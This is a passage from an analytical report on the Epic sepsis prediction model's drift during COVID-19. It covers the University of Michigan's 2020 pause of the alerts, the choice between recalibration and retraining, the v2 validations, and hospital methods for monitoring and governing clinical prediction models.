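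Recalibration alone can correct some kinds of drift. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, analysed 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive care units between September 2010 and January 2020. They fitted a model of death in intensive care to earlier admissions, tested it on the next period, and repeated this moving forward in time. In the last period, which began in late 2016, the model still ranked patients well but predicted too many deaths. Its weights were still sound and only the overall level of risk was wrong, so subtracting a constant would largely have corrected it. But the data cover a decade of gradual change and stop just before COVID-19 reached Europe's hospitals, so they are not evidence that recalibration would be enough when a new disease causes fever in thousands of people without bacterial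 sepsis.

If a fever had become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis, the model ranked patients in the wrong order. Suppose Ed has COVID-19 and scores 9, although his true risk of bacterial sepsis is 3%. Fay, who is recovering from bowel surgery and does not have COVID-19, scores 7, and her true risk is 10%. Any single threshold low enough to flag Fay also flags Ed. Adding COVID-19 status to the model as an input that divides the odds by four lowers Ed's score to 2.4 and leaves Fay's at 7, so a threshold of 6 flags only Fay.

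A hospital can leave the scores alone and use a threshold of about 20 for COVID-19 patients and 6 for everyone else. This produces the same alerts as dividing the odds of every COVID-19 patient by four and keeping a threshold of 6. The separate threshold accounts for COVID-19 status, which the model lacks as an input, but it could also miss patients like Dan, who had COVID-19 and an unnoticed infection from an intravenous line and scored only 7.

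### What a hospital could change in v1

Hospitals could not alter v1's coefficients, but they could change the threshold and set different ones for different units. Saint Louis already used a higher threshold on the wards than in the emergency department. Hospitals that gathered COVID-19 patients on separate wards could perhaps have set a much higher threshold there, as a rough version of the two-threshold scheme. No published account describes a hospital doing so in spring 2020.

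Hospitals also decide which patients the alert covers. Aquino reports that the model at Saint Louis was set to monitor mainly patients in the emergency department and on the general wards. A hospital could have partially paused the alert by excluding its COVID-19 wards.

Applying a model to more kinds of patients can greatly increase its false alerts, as a case from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model that estimates the risk of suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have either. After the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group in February 2021, that number rose to 136, but it was still about 22 among the original kind of patient.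 Retraining would have been an odd response, because the model's performance had hardly changed for the patients it was first meant for.

Hospitals can also choose who receives the alert. The Houston researchers suggest different thresholds for nurses and physicians. MetroHealth sent its alert to pharmacists as well as emergency staff. In Houston the warning interrupted anyone who opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more. A hospital could instead put these patients on a list for one team to review at set times, which would interrupt nurses less often without changing the number of patients flagged.

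Many hospitals also let staff mute an alert for some hours. This would not have lowered the 43% rise, because the 24-hospital study already counted each patient at most once a day, but it would have spared nurses some repeat alerts. However, Tuttle and colleagues found that v2's AUROC fell from 0.62 when they tested every score separately to 0.53, close to guessing, when they simulated muting each alert for eight hours. They think false alerts early in a stay caused later ones to be muted that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

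### The case for the pause

The nurses were right about the number of alerts, and the alerts they lost were probably of little use. Before the pandemic, v1 had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and Kamran and colleagues found that its predictions were no better than guessing before staff suspected sepsis. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes a similar result from a review of 226 patients with infections at another hospital that used a threshold of 6. Many alerts came well after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, and several patients whom a panel of physicians judged to have sepsis never triggered one.

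The change in patients probably made matters worse. Lyons and colleagues found v1 less accurate at hospitals with sicker patients. Malcom reports their suggestion that such models "may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals". In April 2020, nearly every hospital with many COVID-19 patients had become a higher-acuity hospital. A comparison between hospitals is only indirect evidence of how the model's accuracy changes at one hospital over time, but it is consistent with the complaints.

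The pause was also quick to put in place and easy to reverse. Waiting for an accuracy study would have left the alerts running through the worst weeks of the surge. Wong and colleagues argue that health systems have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly, and Michigan evidently could disable them.

### The case against it

A pause removes correct alerts along with false ones. The best measure of that loss comes from Michigan's pre-pandemic test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7.2%) set off an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. Some accounts misreport this figure. MedCity News, for example, wrote that the model identified sepsis in only "7% of patients whose diagnosis was missed by a clinician", but the 7% is a share of all patients with sepsis.

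The share among late-treated patients must be higher. Besides the 183, only the 1,709 patients whom the model missed could have been treated late. That makes at most 1,892 late-treated patients, of whom the model flagged at least 9.7%. The true share could be much higher, because clinicians must have treated many of the 1,709 on time.

The test covered 319 days, so the 183 patients averaged about four a week. At pre-pandemic rates, a pause at Michigan would have deprived roughly that many patients, at most, of an alert that might have helped. Some of the alerts must have come too late to help, and if staff could already see them, the warnings had not led to timely treatment for these patients. To find the four, staff would have had to assess 153 flagged patients a week, which takes about 25 hours at ten minutes each.

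The benefit of those hours can be estimated very roughly by assuming that the 4% rise in mortality per hour of delay is causal and relative, and that a patient treated promptly has a 10% risk of death. If alerts brought antibiotics forward by six hours for all four patients, they would prevent about one death every nine weeks, or one for every 240 hours of work. If they saved only 0.7 hours, the difference in MetroHealth's trial, preventing one death would take nearly 2,300 hours of work. Both estimates assume one assessment per hospital stay, and answering a repeat alert every day would take staff several times as long. The alerts look like a good use of nursing time in a normal year if the first estimate is right, but if the second is right, it is easy to think of better uses for those hours in April 2020.

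The MetroHealth trial is the strongest evidence that v1 could help patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that patients spent 24.1 of 28 days alive and out of hospital with the alert and 22.5 without it. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports no increase in harmful treatment, such as too much intravenous fluid.

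This is hard to reconcile with v1's poor record at finding sepsis that staff have not suspected. One likely explanation is that the alert also went to pharmacists, who could prepare a drug sooner even when the physician already suspected sepsis. But the trial took place in an emergency department, where most patients had just arrived, and Michigan's complaints came from nurses. An alert could save less time on a ward where most patients had been receiving treatment for days.

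It is harder to settle whether overload makes an alert more or less useful. Tired clinicians with too many patients are more likely to overlook sepsis, so a machine that checks every chart should help them more, but they also have less time to check its warnings. With a PPV of 12%, the lack of time seems likely to outweigh the benefit on a ward where staff already watch everyone closely. It may not on an ordinary surgical ward, where physicians had been called away and a patient like Fay could go unnoticed. As far as the published accounts show, the pause stopped the alerts on both kinds of ward.

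The most serious objection to the pause is that Michigan had alternatives. It could have raised the threshold until the daily count of alerts returned to its February level, or kept the alerts on only outside the COVID-19 wards. Either would have needed only the scores. Nobody has published the distribution of scores in those weeks, so we cannot tell what threshold would have been high enough or how much sepsis it would have missed. There is also no public record of whether the committee considered these options. The pause seems reasonable as an emergency measure for a few weeks, but the longer it lasted, the more it needed evidence that the alerts were doing harm, and Michigan does not seem to have published any.

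### Switching the alerts back on

A fall in alert volume alone does not justify restarting the model, because its accuracy may not have recovered. A hospital needs to know how many alerts each threshold would produce now, how many of them would be correct, and how many would come before treatment. It also has to decide beforehand whether to count viral sepsis.

For this reason the software should keep computing scores during a pause. The hospital can then try out any threshold on recent patients without interrupting nurses. The test is also fairer, because scores that staff don't see can't influence treatment. A live alert may prompt the blood culture and antibiotics that most research definitions count as evidence of sepsis, so it appears correct partly because it went off.

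A large hospital could run the test quickly. Before the pandemic, v1 flagged about 22 new hospitalizations a day at Michigan, so it would take nine days to collect 200. If physicians reviewed those 200 charts and found sepsis in 12%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a PPV of 5% or 20%, but not to distinguish 12% from 14%. Measuring sensitivity takes more work, because reviewers must also look for sepsis among patients who never set off an alert. With 100 sepsis cases and a sensitivity of 33%, the margin is about nine points. A small hospital would need months for either measurement. Both also require reviewers with time to read charts, and they probably did not have that time in April 2020.

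Staff also need to know when a model is paused and when it returns. Davis and colleagues point out that bringing back a paused model may require more explanation than a banner on the screen. The same applies when the pause starts, because a nurse who has worked with the alerts for a year could take their absence as a sign that the patient is safe.

### What ESM v2 improved

v2 is a gradient-boosted tree model. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, each of which asks a few questions about the chart, such as whether the temperature is above a certain value and whether the white-cell count is too. The software fits the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones left. A fever can therefore add more to one patient's score than to another's, depending on the rest of the chart, which v1's simple sum did not allow. Tuttle and colleagues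 count 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates.

Mass General Brigham tuned v2 on about 250,000 of its own hospital visits from January to May 2023. Epic specified the model's structure and inputs, and the hospital system matched the inputs to its records and trained the model on that data. It then ran v2 silently from March to August 2024, before it considered showing the scores to clinicians, as Dutta and colleagues describe.

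The largest test so far is the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. All four had tuned v2 on their own past data. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which v2 caught 60% of sepsis cases before they met the Sepsis-3 criteria.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
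| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

v2 was clearly better than v1. The four systems went on computing v1 silently after they switched, so the researchers could compare both models on the same patients. v1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at the same 60% sensitivity its PPV was 7% to 14%. This is a fairer comparison than setting v2's results beside the 0.63 from Michigan's earlier test, which used a different definition of sepsis and only hospitalized patients.

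One hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. A score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan's threshold but not at the other three. Dutta and colleagues warn that a v2 score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital cannot interpret a threshold without checking it against its own outcomes.

At Michigan, v2's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 83% imply that it would still flag about 19% of visits, nearly the same share as v1 flagged in 2018 and 2019. The hospital would find a larger share of its sepsis cases, but nearly seven of every eight flagged patients would not have sepsis. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours of the score, staff at the four systems would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case.

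The figures also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because v2's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Many hospitals have been slow to switch to v2. Dutta and colleagues cite Epic's figures showing that in May 2025, 125 organizations used v1, the version Michigan had paused in 2020, and 78 used v2. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used v2, and more than 100 organizations still used v1.

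### Tuning on the past, and retraining on the surge

Local tuning corrects for differences between hospitals but does little about changes over time. Once a hospital has trained v2, the model's trees do not change until someone retrains them. If a new virus filled the wards, v2 would score those patients like the most similar ones in its training data, perhaps people with influenza. The AUROC from an ordinary year cannot predict how well that would work. Dutta and colleagues looked for a week-by-week decline in accuracy and found none, but their study covered less than six months of 2024 and included nothing like the spring of 2020.

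Training on pandemic data gives only limited protection against a new disease. Mass General Brigham's data from early 2023 include COVID-19 patients, and v2 may have learned from them that a feverish patient with a normal white-cell count often has a virus. That association would help with a similar disease but not with one that raises the white-cell count.

Retraining during the surge would have relied on too few cases. Michigan recorded about eight sepsis cases a day before the pandemic. At that rate, four weeks would have supplied about 220, fewer than the 350 data elements that Epic examined when it developed v1. Fitting a model to so few cases can easily build chance patterns into it. Davis and colleagues note that retraining on recent patients also discards the information in the old model, and may do no better than recalibration.

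Even with enough cases, the new weights would have suited a mix of patients that was about to change. In the invented hospital where COVID-19 patients doubled the number of fevers, a fever multiplied the odds of sepsis by about eight before the surge and four during it. If a model retrained in April had learned the factor of four, a surgical patient with a 1% risk who developed a fever in July would have had an estimate of 3.9%, below the threshold of 6. The old model would have raised the estimate to 7.5% and set off an alert.

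Recorded outcomes can also bias a retrained model. If an alert works, a patient gets antibiotics early and may never develop organ failure. The chart then shows warning signs but no sepsis, and a model trained on such charts learns to assign those signs a lower risk. Davis and colleagues warn that such updates can remove the signals that made a model useful. Data from a pause avoid this problem because no alert influenced treatment, but they still reflect what physicians did, including giving antibiotics to most newly admitted COVID-19 patients in March 2020.

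## What monitoring would have shown, and when

At Michigan, nurses noticed that something was wrong with the model. The hospital had a committee for clinical AI, and its software stored every score, but no published account mentions a chart of alert volume or any other routine check before the nurses complained. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts only afterwards.

In that sense nobody was monitoring the model, although nurses saw its output every day and had a committee that listened to them. Many hospitals probably had less oversight than that. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts on clinical AI for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025). One, the chief medical informatics officer of a major academic medical center, recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything".

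Staff complaints can reveal problems that a count of alerts cannot, because a nurse can see when a warning makes no sense for a particular patient. But staff don't complain about alerts that never appear. Before the pandemic, v1 missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, and it took a research study to show this.

### Inputs, outputs and accuracy

A hospital can monitor the data that go into a model, the scores and alerts that come out, or the model's accuracy. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, express these checks as comparisons. For inputs and outputs, the hospital compares recent data with data from a reference period and raises an alarm when

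difference between the two periods > ε

where ε is a limit that the hospital sets beforehand. For accuracy, it raises an alarm when

recent performance < performance at validation − allowed margin

| What the hospital tracks | Data it needs | Time to an answer | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as temperatures and antibiotic orders | Patients' charts | Days to weeks | Whether the change affects the model's accuracy |
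| Outputs, such as scores and alerts | Stored scores, plus the census for a rate | Days to weeks | Whether the alerts are correct |
| Accuracy, such as PPV or calibration | Scores and later outcomes | Weeks to months | Why accuracy changed |

For v1, the inputs to monitor would have included the share of patients with a fever and the share on antibiotics. Two Canadian studies give an idea of how well this kind of monitoring works when it is automated.

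*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. Its detector, a hybrid of input and output monitoring, runs patients' data through a classifier trained on older records and tests whether the outputs for recent patients are distributed differently. The detector found no shift when the pandemic as a whole was compared with earlier years, but with a moving 14-day window it found one in April 2020, the month Michigan paused its alerts.

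The same detector picked up changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It did not detect two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive troponin test, although Finlayson and colleagues cite that switch as a change that can mislead a model. An input monitor can therefore miss a change in what a result means.

Monitoring a model's inputs can also raise an alarm when the model is still working. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto and a model that detects 14 conditions. Their drift detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed. They conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs because performance figures alone don't reveal such changes. Although a hospital manager might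 consider the alarm unnecessary, an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them. In the researchers' simulated shifts, results for single conditions changed more than the averages did.

A proprietary model's outputs are the easiest part to monitor, because the hospital needs only the scores it already receives. The hospital can also record how staff respond to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. A fall in the percentage of alerts acknowledged during a surge would be more direct evidence of alert fatigue than a rise in the number of alerts.

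### A control chart of the published weeks

A control chart, a simple tool from industrial quality control, plots a measurement over time and marks a limit that the measurement should rarely cross if nothing has changed. The weekly table in the 24-hospital study contains enough data to draw one.

In the eight weeks before the week of the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day (standard deviation 42), and the alert rate averaged 9.0% (standard deviation 0.43 percentage points). A common rule sets the limit at three standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1,047 alerts a day and a rate of 10.3%.

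| Week starting on day | Alerts a day | Standard deviations from the mean | Alert rate | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 921 | 0.0 | 9.4% | 0.8 |
| 7 | 911 | −0.2 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| 14 | 1,042 | 2.9 | 15.2% | 14.3 |
| 21 | 1,363 | 10.5 | 20.5% | 26.7 |

The rate crosses its limit in the week starting on day 7, and the count crosses only in the week starting on day 21. Michigan's pause came between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A weekly chart of the rate would have raised an alarm one to three weeks before the pause. A weekly chart of the count would have raised one at about the same time as the pause, hardly any earlier than the nurses did.

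The early alarm would have been easy to misread because the falling census alone was enough to set it off. Even an unchanged 921 alerts a day would have put the rate at 10.7%, over the limit. A committee that investigated would have found that the hospital had cancelled surgery, which it already knew, and would have had no reason to switch anything off. The alarm might still have prompted the committee to check the count every day from then on, and a daily chart could have caught the later rise sooner than a weekly one.

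The timing also depends on a rule chosen in hindsight. The count for the week of day 14 fell about five alerts short of the limit. With a limit of two standard deviations, or 1,005 alerts, the alarm would have come a week earlier, but there would also have been more false alarms in ordinary weeks. The eight baseline weeks were in winter, and a baseline from another season might give different limits.

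The table also pools 24 hospitals and aligns their weeks by each hospital's first case, so no single hospital saw these numbers. A small hospital's chart would have been much noisier. A hospital with 60 patients and a 9% daily alert rate has about 38 alerts a week. If that number varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about 6, and the three-deviation limit is 56. In the week of day 21, the pooled count was 48% above its average. The same rise would have brought this hospital to 56 alerts, which is at the limit. The real variation would probably be larger, because the same patient can be counted on several days.

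Sample size matters for more sophisticated detectors too. Kore and colleagues simulated an increase in the share of male patients. Their method detected the increase once it reached 40% when they used 4,000 X-rays, but never detected it with 500. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months.

### Why accuracy takes longer to measure

Only accuracy monitoring could have shown whether the extra alerts were false, and it would have been slow even at a hospital as large as Michigan's. Before the pandemic, v1 flagged about 153 hospitalizations a week there, about 18 of which involved sepsis. A weekly control chart with a limit three standard deviations below 18 would raise an alarm when the number of flagged hospitalizations with sepsis fell to 6 or fewer.

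If the PPV suddenly halved to about 6%, close to the worst case calculated from the 24-hospital counts, the hospital would expect about 9 correct alerts a week. It would get 6 or fewer in only about 18% of weeks, so the alarm would take five to six weeks on average to go off.

A CUSUM chart adds up the shortfalls from week to week, so a run of moderately bad weeks can trigger it. That would take about three weeks. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) bases its monitoring methods on such charts.

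A hospital must wait for patients' outcomes before it can measure the model's accuracy. The CDC's rule for sepsis normally requires four days of antibiotics, so the hospital can't apply it on the day of the alert. Chart review can be quicker, but it takes physicians' time. Michigan paused the model before most accuracy charts would have shown a change.

The hospital also has to keep using the same counting method. Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 for v2 per hospitalization and 0.62 per score, so a dashboard that switched from the first method to the second would show a large drop even if the model's performance hadn't changed.

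Recorded outcomes can shift when clinicians change their habits. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to the experiment by STAT and MIT, describes sepsis models that researchers trained on Epic's published list of inputs. Their AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.20 over the years, and much of the loss came from the switch to a new system of diagnosis codes in 2015. In the last years of the data, intensive care staff also changed how they took microbiology samples, which moved the recorded onset of sepsis later. A monitor that compares scores with onset times would register such a change even if patients became ill as before.

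Feng and colleagues use a hypothetical model for nausea after surgery to compare several standards a hospital could monitor. The most familiar is the overall PPV. A stricter one is the PPV within chosen groups of patients. For v1 in 2020, the obvious groups were patients with and without COVID-19, and separate figures could have shown whether the false alerts came mainly from COVID-19 patients.

The strictest test checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. It is the most sensitive, but Feng and colleagues warn that an alarm may mean only that the model was poorly calibrated from the start. v1 was already poorly calibrated at the start, so this test might well have raised an alarm before the pandemic.

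### How a useful alert can look like a failing one

Treatment can also make a good model look inaccurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians who see a high risk give fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevents some of the predicted drops in blood pressure.

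Suppose the model flags 100 patients, and 20 of them would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. If staff prevent half of these cases, the records show only 10. The measured PPV is then 10% instead of 20%, and the model seems to overestimate the risk. More effective treatment would lower the measured PPV further. A committee that monitors only the PPV might switch off an alert that had just protected ten patients.

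*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) makes the same point about TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Once staff give a patient additional treatment because of the warning, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Counting these patients as false alarms biases the accuracy figures.

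The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a hospital refuses an intensive treatment to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, more of them die and the prediction looks right. Similarly, a sepsis alert can seem correct because it prompted the culture and antibiotics that count as evidence of sepsis. An unadjusted accuracy figure for a live sepsis alert could therefore be too low or too high.

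Successful treatment probably caused little bias for v1, because the alert saved less than an hour in MetroHealth's trial and, at other hospitals, often came after treatment had begun. Michigan's records from the pause should be free of both kinds of bias, which would make them unusually good for measuring v1's accuracy, but nobody has published such a measurement.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also remove the bias by randomizing treatment. That may be acceptable for nausea after surgery, which is rarely dangerous, but a hospital could not ethically withhold antibiotics at random from patients who may have sepsis. It can instead show the alert for some patients and hide it for others, as MetroHealth did, or randomize whole wards, as Balcarcel and colleagues propose. Such trials are slow, and Balcarcel and colleagues concede that patients and practice may change before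 the results arrive.

Models can also affect one another's accuracy. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions. If staff act on one model and prevent sepsis, they also prevent some deaths, which changes the data for any model that predicts death. According to I.M. Matters (2023), a mortality model in the simulation lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a kidney injury model had been in use. The researchers recommend recording when predictions influence treatment, because most corrections for the effect need that information.

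### The 2021 checklist

The July 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, includes a checklist of 14 questions about changes that could affect a model. For each question, it lists separate tasks for the governing committee and frontline clinicians.

| Kind of change | What the questions cover | The committee's tasks | Frontline clinicians' tasks |
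|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | New measuring devices, coding systems and records software | Check the model's inputs before a change, and watch inputs and outputs afterwards | Report new equipment, new documentation templates and data errors |
| Population and setting | Different patients, new clinical settings, new treatments, disease incidence, seasons and new diseases | Track accuracy, calibration and the mix of diagnoses; test the model silently in new settings; keep a channel open for reports | Report unusual groups of patients, and risks that seem consistently too high or too low |
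| Behaviour | Financial incentives, patients' habits, clinical practice, disease definitions and reliance on AI | Ask hospital leaders about coming changes; recheck models when definitions change; train staff | Report small changes in practice, and watch for their own overreliance on the model |

The letter also recommends that committees tell clinicians who report a problem that somebody has read the report and, where appropriate, acted on it. Staff who get no answer may stop reporting.

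In mid-March 2020, a committee could have answered yes to at least three of the checklist's questions without any data. There was a new disease, the incidence of several illnesses was changing, and physicians were changing their practice. The checklist could therefore have given an earlier warning than any control chart. But the committee would have answered yes for nearly every model in the hospital, and the checklist does not measure how serious each change is.

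A committee would have had to work out which models depended most on fever, breathing rate and heart rate. That would have put v1 near the top of the list. Michigan's *C. difficile* model, which used few vital signs, would have been much lower, and it did keep ranking patients well.

### What hospitals do now

Most US hospitals that use predictive models now report some monitoring. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey, usually answered by hospitals' chief information officers. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital did. Two-thirds of the hospitals that used predictive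 AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, so Michigan's arrangement is no longer unusual.

A study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, based on 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey, gives a less favourable picture. According to the University of Minnesota, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive specifies that the accuracy tests used the hospitals' own data. The federal analysis of the same year's survey found that 80% tested any models for accuracy, 63% tested all or most for accuracy, and 44% tested all or most for bias. Nong and colleagues probably counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

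According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that used models from their records vendor, like v1, were less likely to test them locally than hospitals that built their own. Vendor models are the more common kind. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and that 74% of those had models from their records vendor. Their article doesn't cover monitoring, so the 2024 figures remain the latest on how many hospitals check their models.

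A hospital that checks a model once a year can truthfully say it monitors the model. One expert Owens and colleagues interviewed said their institution had begun with yearly checks. Checks that infrequent would easily have missed the first wave. Another expert recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice. The experts knew that models decline, and most could describe a failure, but people had nearly always discovered these failures by chance or through an improvised check.

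Owens and colleagues call the situation a "responsibility vacuum". Clinicians, computer scientists and administrators all help introduce a model, but nobody clearly has the job of maintaining it, and institutions reward new projects more than upkeep. They found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centers. Their sample is small, and they recruited partly through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that the survey's 79% includes much light or irregular checking.

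### Proposals, and the hospitals that cannot staff them

Few dispute that hospitals should monitor their models. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks call for it. It is harder to decide how often to check, what should count as an alarm, and who should do the work.

*Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes repeated local tests and applies the idea to the Epic model in hindsight. Such tests could have shown in 2018 or 2019 that v1 performed poorly at Michigan and that many of its alerts came late. They would have helped less in April 2020, unless the hospital had repeated them every few weeks.

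The same problem affects the example plan in *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI. The plan requires a quarterly review, and a new validation if the outcome's prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. The Michigan episode, from the first COVID-19 patient to the pause, took less than a month. However, v1's AUROC before the pandemic was 0.63, already below the plan's threshold.

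Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that every monitoring method should have known rates of false alarms and missed problems. They also want separate tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance, using as few labelled outcomes as possible. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

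If weekly counts vary independently and follow a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations on the control chart above should produce a false alarm in about one week in 740. That assumes the hospital knows the true mean and standard deviation. If it estimates both from only eight weeks of data, the rate is closer to one in 80. A hospital that kept two such charts for each of 40 models would have about one false alarm a week, and its committee could start to ignore the alarms. A longer baseline would make false alarms less frequent.

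Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, propose a way to monitor a commercial model without access to its internal parts. Five other models check each brain scan for bleeding, and the radiologist sees how many agree with the commercial model. Low agreement is a reason to look at the scan again. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, the method helped most when the commercial model reported a bleed. When it reported none and bleeds were rare, false warnings often outweighed the benefit.

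This probably would not have worked for sepsis in 2020. Five models trained on a hospital's earlier records would all have learned that fever and fast breathing suggest sepsis. They would probably have agreed with v1 about a COVID-19 patient, which would have made a wrong alert look more reliable.

The main objection to all these proposals is that many hospitals don't have the staff to carry them out. In the 2024 survey, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones, and local testing was also less common at hospitals with fewer resources. Fang and colleagues accept that their method needs labelled data and computing power that some institutions lack. They argue that monitoring "cannot rest solely with individual institutions" and that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to make it possible.

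The objection is strong for accuracy monitoring, which needs physicians to review patient records or analysts to build reliable outcome measures, but much weaker for monitoring alert volume. A hospital that can export its daily alerts and census can keep both charts in a spreadsheet, and one person could update them in a few minutes a week. Someone must also have the authority to act on them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee models in use, found that monitoring was more useful when someone was clearly responsible for it and there was a way to take corrective action. Michigan had both in April 2020, which is probably why complaints from nurses were enough to bring about the pause.

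The small hospital has only about 38 alerts a week, a statistical problem that more staff would not solve. It would gain more from combining its figures with those of similar hospitals, or from hearing quickly about problems elsewhere. Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that a health system that notices a problem with medical AI has no obvious way to tell others. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, and the letter describing the pause appeared in July 2021.

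## What the model's secrecy changed

Epic's sepsis model is proprietary. Epic does not publish the coefficients, so outsiders cannot see how much weight each input carries, and only Epic could change those weights. Independent evidence of the model's accuracy was also scarce in April 2020, when hospitals had little beyond Epic's own figures and Colorado's 2019 study.

| | Did it cause the rise in alerts? | Did it delay the discovery? | Did it hinder diagnosis or repair? |
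|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished coefficients | No | No | Yes, it was hard to tell which inputs were responsible |
| Little independent evidence | No | Not of the rise, but it hid how weak the model already was | Yes, there was no good baseline to compare with |
| Updates controlled by Epic | Probably not | No | Yes, hospitals could change only the settings around the model |

Hospitals could see the rise in alerts despite the model's secrecy because they received every score. Nurses at Michigan noticed the extra alerts within four weeks, and Wong and colleagues later counted them at 24 hospitals without needing the model's coefficients.

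Epic was only partly responsible for the shortage of evidence, since a hospital can compare the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes. Michigan's test used hospitalizations through October 2019, but the results came out in June 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Tech Brew (2021). If Michigan's committee had seen those results by April 2020, it would have known that only about one alert in eight was correct even in normal times, and it might have switched the alerts off before the pandemic.

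Epic's control over updates probably didn't cause the rise in alerts either, since nobody could have fitted a model to COVID-19 patients before the disease appeared. But that control could have made the problem last longer, because a hospital that found the cause could not correct the model's weights itself.

### What the coefficients would have explained

ESM v1 adds up weighted inputs, so any change in the average log-odds on a ward splits into one part for each input:

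change in average log-odds = b₁ × change in average x₁ + b₂ × change in average x₂ + …

Suppose the share of patients with a fever on one ward rises from 10% to 50%, and the share on antibiotics rises from 30% to 65%. If a fever multiplies the odds of sepsis by 1.5 and an antibiotic order multiplies them by 1.4, the rise in fevers adds 0.16 to the average log-odds and the rise in antibiotic orders adds 0.12. If the factors are 1.2 and 2 instead, fevers add 0.07 and antibiotic orders add 0.24.

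Without the coefficients, the hospital can't tell whether fever or antibiotics are mainly responsible for the alerts, because the charts are identical in both cases. The sensible response depends on the cause. If it is mainly fever, a higher threshold for COVID-19 patients might help. If it is mainly antibiotics, the hospital could hide the alert for patients already receiving them.

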